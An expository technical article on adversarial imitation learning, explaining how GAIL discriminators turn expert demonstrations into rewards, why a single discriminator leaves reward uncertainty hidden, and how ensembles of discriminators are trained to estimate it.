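# Ensembles of Discriminators as a Model of Reward Uncertainty in Adversarial Imitation Learning

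## How does adversarial imitation learning turn demonstrations into a reward?

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of methods for teaching an agent a task from recordings of an expert, without a hand-written reward. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The approach dates from 2016 and suits tasks such as walking, which are easy to record but hard to specify. Because recordings never fully determine the reward, some researchers train an ensemble of discriminators and treat their disagreement as a measure of how uncertain the reward is. Whether this measure is sound depends on what a single discriminator computes.

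### The terms, on a walking robot

For a two-legged robot learning to walk, the state s consists of its joint angles, speeds and torso tilt at one instant, and an action a is a set of motor commands. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is a recording of an expert's walk, usually as a sequence of state-action pairs. The expert can be a person or another controller. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) also surveys methods that use states alone.

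A reward r(s,a) is a number that scores one step. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over a whole trajectory, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37. Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error search for a policy with a high expected return.

The last term is the occupancy measure, which records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state-action pair:

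ρ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the values sum to one. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) uses this form and shows that a policy's expected return is its average reward under ρ_π, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under every reward. Each occupancy measure also belongs to exactly one policy, so a robot that matches the expert's occupancy measure has copied the expert, whatever the expert was trying to achieve.

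### Two older routes

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as supervised learning. It trains a network to take in the robot's state and output the action that the expert took there. The method needs no reward and no trial and error. When the robot walks on its own, however, a small mistake tips it into a lean that the expert never showed. The network has no data for that lean, so the next mistake tends to be worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as motor torques, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable. The problem looks milder with discrete states and actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites work in which changing the loss function may be enough to stop the error from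 growing with task length.

Inverse reinforcement learning first looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. Because the reward ranks whole trajectories rather than single decisions, compounding error is not an issue. However, many of these algorithms need a lot of computation because they run reinforcement learning repeatedly in an inner loop as they adjust the reward. The problem is also underspecified. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) point out in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Many less trivial rewards fit the expert's behaviour equally well, a problem known as reward ambiguity.

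### The GAIL game

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, the method that made adversarial imitation popular. Ho and Ermon questioned why one should spend computation on learning a reward when the goal is a policy. They proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning is equivalent to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, where a penalty on the reward function determines how closeness is measured.

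With no penalty at all, the match has to be exact. That is useless in practice, since a handful of recordings covers a tiny part of the space of states, and an exact match would bar the robot from every state that the expert happened not to visit. Older methods allowed only rewards built from a fixed list of features, which scales well but fails if no such reward explains the expert. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that turns closeness into a classification problem. Their objective is

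min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

Here D(s,a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert. The two averages run over the expert's pairs and the learner's. H(π) measures the randomness of the policy, and λ sets how much that randomness is worth. The discriminator's weights move to raise the expression and the policy's weights move to lower it. (Ho and Ermon used D for the probability that the pair came from the *learner*. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that most modern code flips this, and the formulas here follow the modern usage.)

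Training alternates between the two sides:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Label the expert's pairs 1 and the learner's pairs 0, and adjust the discriminator's weights to classify them better.
3. Compute a reward for each of the learner's pairs from the discriminator's output. In the original method this is −log(1 − D(s,a)).
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on those rewards, then return to step 1.

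In step 4, Ho and Ermon used an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update, because the estimated gradient is noisy. Santana illustrates one round with made-up scores. An expert trajectory scores 0.9 and the learner's scores 0.3. After a policy update, the learner's new trajectory scores 0.7. Retraining the discriminator then lowers the same trajectory's score to 0.5. This drop comes from a change in the reward, not in the robot's walk. The reward measures the difference between the expert and the learner, and retraining sharpened that measurement.

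Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with expert trajectories of only about 50 state-action pairs each. On most of the harder, physics-based tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never got past 60%. Cloning did better on one task, Reacher, where it needed fewer demonstrations. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) offers an explanation for why adversarial methods usually do better. Cloning matches what the expert does in a given state, whereas adversarial methods also match which states the expert gets into. Based on its experiments, the paper attributes most of the gain to matching those states.

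GAIL can learn from as few as 200 expert steps but may need up to 25 million steps of the learner's own practice, according to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018). The paper's variant reuses old experience, which cuts the number of practice steps by a factor of about ten on average. Because of this reuse, its discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies rather than the current policy alone.

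Adversarial imitation does not always outperform simpler methods. Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave several algorithms an equal tuning budget on four simulated robots, and GAIL did worse than behavioral cloning on three of them. They kept one in twenty of a million recorded steps, which is far more data than Ho and Ermon's learners saw, so the result fits the view that adversarial training helps mainly when demonstrations are scarce. Still, they advised trying non-adversarial methods first.

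### What the best discriminator computes

Hold the policy fixed and suppose that the discriminator trains to perfection. What does it output? Leaving out the entropy term, which does not involve D, a single state-action pair contributes to the objective

ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D)

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure at that pair and ρ_π the learner's. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives ρ_E/D = ρ_π/(1 − D), and hence

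D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. The same formula appears, for real and generated data, in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the work on generative models from which GAIL takes its game. Now 1 − D* equals ρ_π / (ρ_E + ρ_π), and dividing one by the other cancels the denominators:

log[D* / (1 − D*)] = log(ρ_E / ρ_π)

The left side is the log-odds, or logit, which a neural classifier computes before converting it to a probability. The right side is the logarithm of the density ratio, which compares how often the expert and the learner visit the pair. If the expert lands on its heel in some state three times as often as the robot does, D* is 0.75 and the log-odds are log 3, about 1.1. If the robot does it three times as often as the expert, D* is 0.25 and the log-odds are about −1.1.

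Substituting D* back into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a distance-like quantity that is zero only when they coincide. When they do, D* is 1/2 and the reward is the same for every pair the robot visits, so the reward can't distinguish better steps from worse ones. The objective also puts no constraint on D where neither the expert nor the learner ever goes, because both densities are zero there.

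Real discriminators are trained on finite samples, with only a few gradient steps per round, so they don't reach D* and their logits only estimate the log density ratio.

### Three ways to read a reward off the discriminator

Three formulas for turning D into a reward are common. All of them increase with the density ratio, so they rank state-action pairs identically for a fixed discriminator. They differ in sign and in where they are steep.

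| Reward | As D approaches 0 | D = 0.01 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.99 | As D approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | falls to 0 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 | grows without limit |
| log D | falls without limit | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 | rises to 0 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | falls without limit | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 | grows without limit |

The first is GAIL's original reward. It is nearly flat when D is close to 0, so a stumble that scores D = 0.01 and a fall that scores D = 0.001 earn almost the same reward. The second separates those two sharply but hardly distinguishes good behavior from very good. The third is the log-odds, which is steep at both ends. It is the reward used in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method related to GAIL that aims to recover a reward that remains usable when the environment changes.

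The sign of the reward matters because it can encourage the robot to prolong an episode or end it early. Under −log(1 − D), every step earns a positive reward, so the robot gains by prolonging the episode, whether or not it walks like the expert. Under log D, every step's reward is negative, so the robot can avoid further penalties by falling over early. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first problem with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 to the goal, while a second policy returns from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. Their discriminator gives 1/2 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 2/3 for reaching the goal, and roughly 0 for the step back. With natural logarithms and γ = 0.99, the second policy's return is about 2.44, higher than the expert's 1.78.

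The log-odds can take either sign, but early in training they are mostly negative because the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's poor behavior from the expert's. Standard code implicitly assigns zero reward to everything after an episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues propose a fix that works for any of the formulas: they add an explicit "episode over" state and let the discriminator learn a reward for it.

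*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared the reward formulas across more than 500,000 trained agents. On tasks where episodes vary in length, −log(1 − D) did much better than the others, but this advantage disappeared when the extra state was added. Much of what had looked like imitation was therefore probably due to the bonus for staying alive. With the extra state, the log-odds worked best on demonstrations from artificial agents, and −log(1 − D) on demonstrations from humans.

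The choice of formula is still not settled. Chirra and colleagues had a language model search for better formulas, and the best one was a bounded S-shaped curve that matches no standard divergence. At a log-odds value of −2, which they associate with near-random behaviour, GAIL's formula gives a reward of 0.13 and the new one gives 0.002. The new formula raised returns by 12.5% over GAIL on the game used for the search.

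### Where the method is in use

Adversarial imitation learning is now widely used in robotics, mostly through a technique called adversarial motion priors. A discriminator compares short pieces of the robot's motion with recorded motion, and its output becomes a "style" reward used alongside an ordinary task reward. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) trains a humanoid this way on 127 clips of human walking, with a weight of 0.9 on the task reward and 0.1 on the style reward. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) uses separate recordings for walking and running, because training on both together produced a fast walk with long strides instead of a run. *FMP* (2026) describes a practical drawback of training the discriminator together with one policy, which is that each new policy needs a new discriminator and access to the full set of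 recordings. Some recent work replaces the discriminator with a generative model trained once in advance.

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) applies the same adversarial setup to language models. A critic learns to tell expert answers from the model's answers, and the model trains on the critic's judgments. The density ratio reflects every difference between expert and learner, relevant or not, and this old weakness is easy to see in language models. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that plain expert-versus-model labels teach the critic to recognise writing style instead of sound reasoning, and it relabels the data to prevent this.

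Something similar may have happened in *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a robotics benchmark built on a game with a peg and a ball. Its GAIL discriminator learned a sensible feature, since the logit fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball, but the logits spanned a narrow range and made a weak reward. The discriminator may have separated the expert from the learner on speed alone, because the expert moved at up to 0.2 metres per second and the learner at up to 1.0.

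### Uncertainty, posteriors and ensembles

In cases like these, we would like to know how far to trust the reward. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. For example, if every demonstration takes place on a flat floor, the right reward for climbing stairs is epistemically uncertain. The randomness of a gust of wind, however, remains no matter how many demonstrations we collect.

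Bayesian statistics represents such uncertainty with a posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data. To calculate it, one multiplies each hypothesis's prior, its probability before seeing the data, by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the hypotheses are reward functions and the data are demonstrations. In practice, an exact posterior over the weights of a neural network cannot be computed.

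An ensemble is a substitute that needs less computation. It consists of K discriminators trained for the same task from different random starting weights, which give K rewards for every state-action pair. The spread of these rewards, usually their standard deviation, measures the disagreement. Arulkumaran and Lillrank remark that ensembles of neural networks are known to give reasonable uncertainty estimates on data unlike their training data. Their remark is about ensembles in general, though, and discriminators are unusual members because half of their training data changes whenever the policy does.

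## What does a single discriminator leave unknown about the reward?

A discriminator's reward can be misleading for four reasons. First, there may be so few demonstrations that some behaviour looks typical of the expert only by chance. Second, a state-action pair may lie in a region that neither the expert nor the learner has visited. Third, many rewards may explain the expert's behaviour equally well. Fourth, the learner changes during training, which changes the discriminator's output even though the expert stays the same. More demonstrations reliably fix only the first problem.

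### Chance in small samples

Suppose we have 100 steps from the expert and 100 from the learner. One particular pair, say a heel strike at a certain knee angle, occurs three times among the expert's steps and once among the learner's. The estimated density ratio is 3, so the estimated log-odds are log 3, about 1.10. How far could chance have moved that figure? If we treat the occurrences as rare independent events, a count of n has a variance of about n, and its logarithm has a variance of about 1/n. The variances of the two logarithms add up:

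standard error ≈ √(1/3 + 1/1) ≈ 1.15

The estimate lies less than one standard error from zero, so even its sign is uncertain. The usual 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to 3.4, so the expert might make this step anywhere from a third as often as the learner to 29 times as often. The formula is rough for such small counts, but an exact calculation supports the same conclusion. If both made the step equally often and it turned up four times in all, the expert would account for three or more about 31% of the time.

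With 300 occurrences in 10,000 expert steps and 100 in 10,000 learner steps, the standard error falls to 0.12. If only the expert's data grows, the standard error is still 1.00, because nearly all of it comes from the learner's single occurrence. The learner can collect more samples by practicing, without new demonstrations. With unlimited practice and the original three expert occurrences, the standard error is √(1/3), or 0.58.

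A real discriminator differs from this example in two ways. First, consecutive steps of a walk resemble each other, so 100 steps from one recording hold less information than 100 independent ones. Second, exact joint angles almost never recur, so the network has to pool nearby pairs, which makes the estimate less noisy but blurs real differences between them.

Unlimited data would remove this error if the expert kept returning to every state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, estimate an expert's policy from the share of times the expert takes each action in each state. These shares converge to the true probabilities under that condition, which an expert who never leaves a flat floor doesn't meet.

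### Pairs that nobody visits

On pairs that neither side visits, the training objective leaves the discriminator free, but a network still returns a number. To see where the number comes from, take a very small discriminator that computes its logit from the robot's lean x and the height h of the step in front of it:

logit = w₁x + w₂h + b

All the recordings and practice take place on a flat floor, so h is always zero. Every term in the gradient for w₂ has h as a factor, so the gradient is also zero and w₂ keeps its random starting value throughout training. Two copies can therefore fit the flat-floor data identically even if w₂ starts at 2 in one and −2 in the other. At a stair with h = 1, if the rest of the logit is zero, the first copy outputs 0.88 and the second outputs 0.12.

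Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks weights towards zero, drives w₂ to 0 in both copies. Both then output 0.5 at the stair, so they agree even though neither has any data about it.

Deep networks are harder to analyze, but their starting weights and architecture also determine what the data leave open. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If we scale an input up far enough, it enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gap between the logits grows with distance, and for almost every direction the network's confidence in one class approaches 100%. Radial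 basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular training points, instead approach equal probabilities for all classes.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different tendency on eight image and text datasets. As inputs became less familiar, predictions moved towards the best constant prediction, the output a network would give if it had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this is the share of each label in the training data. The output of a discriminator trained on equal numbers of expert and learner pairs should therefore move towards 0.5 as pairs become less familiar. Kang and colleagues attribute the effect to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals, so the network's constant terms determine the output.

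The two findings are compatible. Hein and colleagues' theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit, while pixels and joint angles are bounded. Kang and colleagues worked with high-dimensional inputs and also report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are constructed to fool the network. A walking robot's discriminator takes inputs with far fewer dimensions than an image, so I would not use either result to predict what it outputs on a staircase.

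More demonstrations fill these gaps only if they cover new situations. A thousand more walks on a flat floor add no information about stairs. The learner's exploration also fills gaps, but one-sidedly. If the robot tries the stairs and the expert never did, every state-action pair from the stairs enters the training data with the learner's label and its reward falls, even though the recordings contain no evidence about whether the expert would climb them.

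### Many rewards, one expert

Reward ambiguity would remain even if the expert walked forever and visited everything. To show this, let Φ be any bounded function that assigns a number to each state. Add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from a state s to the next state s′. Along a trajectory that starts in s₀, the additions have the discounted sum

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

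Each later term γᵗΦ(sₜ) cancels because it appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the last term shrinks to zero. The return of every trajectory from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policy stays the same. This is potential-based shaping, and Φ is the potential. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) add that the gap in expected return between any policy and the best one also stays the same, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

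*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) also proves that any change to the reward other than shaping or multiplying by a positive constant can alter the best policy in some environment, unless we assume something about how the environment behaves. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that shaping remains the only harmless addition even with certain kinds of knowledge about the environment.

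For one particular environment, the recordings can leave even more of the reward undetermined, depending on how the expert chooses actions. An expert who always takes the best action shows which action is best but not by how much, so we can lower the reward of any rejected action without contradicting the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) gives the exact set of rewards that fit. We can construct any of them by choosing a long-run value for each state, setting the rewards for the expert's actions to produce those values, and giving every other action a reward low enough that taking it would yield less than the state's value. In states that the expert never visits, the only restriction on the reward is that leaving the expert's path must not be better than staying on it.

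A less consistent expert reveals more. Cao and colleagues assume an expert who trades reward against randomness, with a weight λ on the randomness, so that a slightly worse action is only slightly less likely. The frequencies of the second-best actions then show how much worse they are. Every reward that explains such a policy π has the form

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the state. The last two terms are, on average over next states, potential-based shaping with Φ = −v. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, and the 10 values of v remain free.

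Since one number per state is missing, information of a different kind can supply it:

- **A second setting.** If two experts share a reward but discount the future differently, or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues caution that the equations can be badly conditioned, in which case small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.
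- **A known zero.** *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a condition from van der Laan and colleagues, who assume that some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. This gives one equation per state and determines the reward exactly.
- **A deadline.** An expert with a fixed finish time behaves differently as the end approaches, and the change is informative. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study such experts in environments without randomness, where every state-action pair can lead to every other. With a long enough deadline, the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every possible loop.

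A walking robot illustrates the loop condition. Suppose the robot could only alternate left and right steps. We could add 1 to the reward of every left step and subtract 1/γ from that of every right step, and each left-right pair would still have the same discounted total. Letting the robot stand still breaks this pattern, because standing still is a loop of length 1. For this reason, Kim and colleagues advise neuroscientists who want to infer a mouse's preferences in a maze to let the mouse stay put.

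Random transitions can prevent behaviour from revealing the reward. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, the next state is random whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to behave differently when one state is worth 10 points more than the others.

The ambiguity often doesn't matter for a robot that will walk in the environment of the recordings. Skalse and colleagues show that most common kinds of reward data leave open only differences that don't affect the optimal policy there. The ambiguity can matter when the environment changes. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a reward for state-action pairs that has absorbed a shaping term. The term contains the potential of the state the action led to in the original environment. If the action now leads elsewhere, the reward still contains the old state's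 potential, so the shaping terms no longer cancel and the best policy can change.

Rewards that depend on the next state are even less constrained. If an action leads to one of two next states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 2 and 0. If the odds change to 90:10, the averages become 1 and 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity leaves the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the environment has changed. A discriminator D(s,a) doesn't take the next state as input, so this ambiguity doesn't arise for it, but the ambiguity from shaping does.

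### A target that moves with the learner

A GAIL discriminator estimates a density ratio rather than picking a reward from the set that explains the expert, and this ratio shifts whenever the policy does. Suppose the expert spends 3% of its time on some state-action pair. The log-odds for that pair are 1.10 when the learner spends 1% of its time there, zero at 3%, and −0.69 if it overshoots to 6%, even though the expert's preferences haven't changed.

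A second example shows that the current reward may have little to do with the expert's goals. Suppose the expert spends 90% of its time on pair A and 10% on pair B, while the learner spends 98% on A and 2% on B. The log-odds reward is about −0.09 for A and 1.61 for B. A policy that always stayed on B, if the environment allowed it, would earn 1.61 per step, while the expert's behaviour earns an average of 0.08. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) warns that the expert's trajectories need not be optimal under the discriminator's reward.

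The reward is still useful for the next update, since the learner should visit B more. Ho and Ermon describe the discriminator as a *local* cost function, which gives the direction for a small policy step. The reward becomes less accurate as the policy changes between discriminator updates. If the policy doubles its visits to a pair before the discriminator is updated, the log-odds for that pair are too high by log 2, or 0.69.

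Even if unlimited demonstrations let us know the correct log-odds exactly in every round, they would still change from round to round. Fu and colleagues consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward to keep after training, because a perfectly trained discriminator ends up outputting 0.5 everywhere.

### Why one output can't show the difference

A discriminator's output has no separate channel for how much evidence stands behind it. Three very different situations can produce the same 0.5:

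| Expert visits in 10,000 steps | Learner visits in 10,000 steps | Output D | Standard error of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 0 | any value, quite possibly 0.5 | no estimate exists |

In the top row, an output of 0.5 reflects strong evidence that the expert and the learner behave alike, while in the bottom row it reflects weight decay or the drift that Kang and colleagues observed. Extreme outputs are equally ambiguous, because D = 0.99 can come from thousands of expert visits or from a ReLU network extrapolating linearly. The output also doesn't show which other rewards would explain the expert's behavior, or how far the policy has moved since the last update.

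A single network can do somewhat better with a different design. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the classifier and proves that, for ReLU networks, this class dominates the original ones far from the training data. This helps with unfamiliar inputs, but it wouldn't distinguish one visit from 300 or address reward ambiguity.

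### Why the policy finds the errors

Reinforcement learning favors pairs with high estimated rewards, and it cannot distinguish an overestimate from a reward that is actually high. If the policy visited pairs at random, overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel.

Suppose that 100 pairs all have true log-odds of zero, and that the discriminator's errors are independent and normally distributed with the standard error of 1.15 from the heel-strike example. On average, the highest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.9, which corresponds to D = 0.95. With 10 pairs the figure is 1.8, and with 1,000 it is 3.7, so a more thorough search finds larger errors. In a real network, the errors of neighbouring pairs are correlated, so the exact figures would differ, but choosing the maximum still favours pairs that the discriminator overrates.

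Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example with a hand-written reward. A cyclist loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back now earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point, so without discounting, riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. A potential-based bonus would subtract 3 points for the step back, so the round trip would lose 2 points, as it did originally. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal without penalising it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

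Adversarial training can partly correct an overrated reward, which a hand-written reward function cannot do. When the policy concentrates on an overrated state-action pair, that pair fills the learner's half of the training data, and the next discriminator update lowers its reward. This correction depends on updating the discriminator in time. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) warn in *Generative Adversarial Nets* that a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator can collapse onto a few outputs. In the same way, a policy can concentrate on a few overrated pairs.

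Further discriminator training also leaves some errors uncorrected. If the expert stumbled in one of three recordings, a learner that matches the recordings will stumble too. If the discriminator underrates a useful recovery step that neither the expert nor the policy has tried, the policy is unlikely to try it and produce the data that would correct the mistake. If someone freezes the discriminator and trains a new policy on it, the corrections stop, and the new policy can settle on behavior that exploits errors the old policy never exposed.

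## Why do discriminators with different starting weights disagree, and how is the ensemble trained?

A single discriminator's output doesn't show how much evidence supports it, but comparing several discriminators can give some indication. If they all fit the same recordings but give different rewards for climbing a stair, the recordings did not determine that reward. The usual way to build such a set is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a general method for neural networks.

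Deep ensembles need few changes to ordinary training. Each network starts from its own random weights and trains separately on the whole dataset, shuffled in its own order. The ensemble then averages the networks' predicted probabilities. The recommended default is five networks. The loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that no other prediction scores better on average than the true probabilities. GAIL's discriminator loss is already a proper scoring rule, so a discriminator can join an ensemble unchanged.

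### Where the disagreement comes from

In the small discriminator from the flat-floor example, the weight w₂ on the step height h keeps its random starting value because h is always zero in training. Suppose five ensemble members start with w₂ at 0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 1.6 and −0.7. After training, they agree everywhere on the flat floor. At a stair with h = 1, if the rest of the logit is zero, their logits equal their w₂ values, with a standard deviation of 1.09. At h = 2, the standard deviation doubles to 2.19.

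In this example, the data determine where the disagreement vanishes, and the random starting weights determine how large it is elsewhere. Halving the scale of the starting weights also halves the disagreement at the stair, even though it adds no information about stairs. We should therefore be careful about treating a disagreement of 1.09 as an error bar of 1.09.

Deep networks can also disagree because their loss has many separate low points, so training from different starts can end in different functions that fit the data about equally well. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) examined this with image classifiers. The final weights of two independent runs were almost orthogonal, and the runs disagreed on the labels of many images despite similar accuracy. Copies saved at different times during one run predicted mostly the same labels.

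The gap was largest on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues trained networks on photographs of animals and vehicles, then showed them pictures of house numbers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between predictions was 0.384 for independent runs and 0.153 for copies from a single run. When they sampled weights from a bell curve fitted around one finished network, the divergence was between 0.034 and 0.087, depending on the kind of curve. They also tested the effects of starting weights and data order separately. Both added diversity, but the starting weights added more.

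A snapshot ensemble takes almost no extra compute to train, but these results show that it is a weak substitute for independent initialisation. Another drawback in adversarial imitation is that the older copies were trained to recognise an older policy, so the ensemble's disagreement partly measures how the policy has changed.

### When the members become too similar

Different starting weights do not guarantee useful disagreement, which tends to shrink as networks grow. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) investigates this effect, called epistemic collapse. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) widened simple networks that classify handwritten digits and found that their disagreement fell while their accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch tentatively suggests that each wide network already behaves like an ensemble because it averages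 over many internal parts, and averages differ less than their components do. Ranking inputs by disagreement still worked, and even separated digits from pictures of clothing slightly better in the wider networks. But because the disagreement values were smaller, a caution penalty tuned on a small discriminator could be too weak for a large one.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) explains the disagreement mathematically for a simplified case, in which networks train only their last layer and have more random features than data points. The variance between members then equals the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and that of an infinitely wide version of it. This variance measures how much the prediction would change if the network were wider. That can differ from how much it would change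 with more demonstrations, which is what we want to know about a reward.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured how disagreement between ensemble members changes with model size. Disagreement fell in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ lies between about 0.08 and 0.20. Making the models ten times larger therefore reduces disagreement by about 17% to 37%. The error that remained after combining the members fell faster, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of the total error. This suggests that ensembles are still useful with larger models.

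Sharing part of the training reduces disagreement more. Members that shared the first half of their training and then continued separately disagreed about 63% less than fully independent runs. The fitted curve predicts a reduction of about 82% if they separate with only a tenth of the run left. Training small add-on weights (LoRA adapters) on a shared network reduced the disagreement by a further factor of two to four.

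Architecture also affects how much the networks disagree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently initialised networks for graph data converged to nearly the same predictions, even when the inputs shifted and errors grew. *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* (2025) reports that diversity can also collapse during training. That is a concern for adversarial imitation, where the discriminators train on the same few recordings for thousands of rounds.

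None of these experiments used discriminators. Discriminators for simulated robots are often small networks, so collapse from network size is probably less of a concern than collapse from shared layers or long training.

### Training K discriminators and one policy

The ensemble version of GAIL changes the training loop in only a few places:

1. Draw K sets of starting weights separately, one for each discriminator D₁, …, D_K, and initialise one policy.
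2. Run the policy and store the state-action pairs it visits.
3. For each member k, draw a batch of the expert's pairs and a batch of the learner's pairs. Adjust that member's weights to increase the average of log Dₖ over the expert's batch plus the average of log(1 − Dₖ) over the learner's.
4. Pass each of the learner's pairs through all K members and record the K rewards.
5. Apply the aggregation rule, for example the mean, to turn them into one reward per pair.
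6. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on that reward, then return to step 2.

The members share the demonstrations, the learner's experience and the policy, but each has its own weights, optimiser state and sequence of random batches. Every member must train in step 3, including those that currently classify badly. Martin and Sandholm (2023) found a problem with updating only the best candidate in *ApproxED*, a method for solving games that keeps several candidate responses to an opponent. The other candidates sometimes never improved, and the ensemble behaved like a single response. They solved this by giving every candidate some weight, with more for the better ones.

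Members of an ordinary deep ensemble never influence each other, but these discriminators do, through the policy they share. Suppose one discriminator overrates a strange hopping gait enough to raise the mean reward. Once the policy tries hopping, all K discriminators train on it as the learner's behaviour, so their rewards for it fall and they probably disagree less about it. They agree more because hopping was labelled as the learner's behaviour, not because of anything in the recordings. Running GAIL K times with K separate policies would keep the members independent, but the robot would need K times as much practice.

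Some systems share network layers as well. *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control* (Xu and Karamouzas, 2021) trains simulated characters to imitate recorded punches and kicks. Its discriminators share every layer except the last, which is initialised separately for each one. Each discriminator receives five consecutive frames of motion and returns a score, and the average score becomes the reward.

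Sharing layers saves computation but limits how much the members can disagree. Let z be the features that the shared layers compute, so that member k's score is wₖ·z + bₖ. If the shared layers give a stair and a flat floor the same features, each member must score them identically. Members that agree about the floor will then agree equally about the stair, whatever their starting weights. With fixed features and the standard GAIL loss, the last layer also has no separate local minima to settle in, so the second source of disagreement disappears. Xu and Karamouzas instead use a hinge loss, which stops adjusting a member on examples it already classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. This may let the members' last layers end up with different weights.

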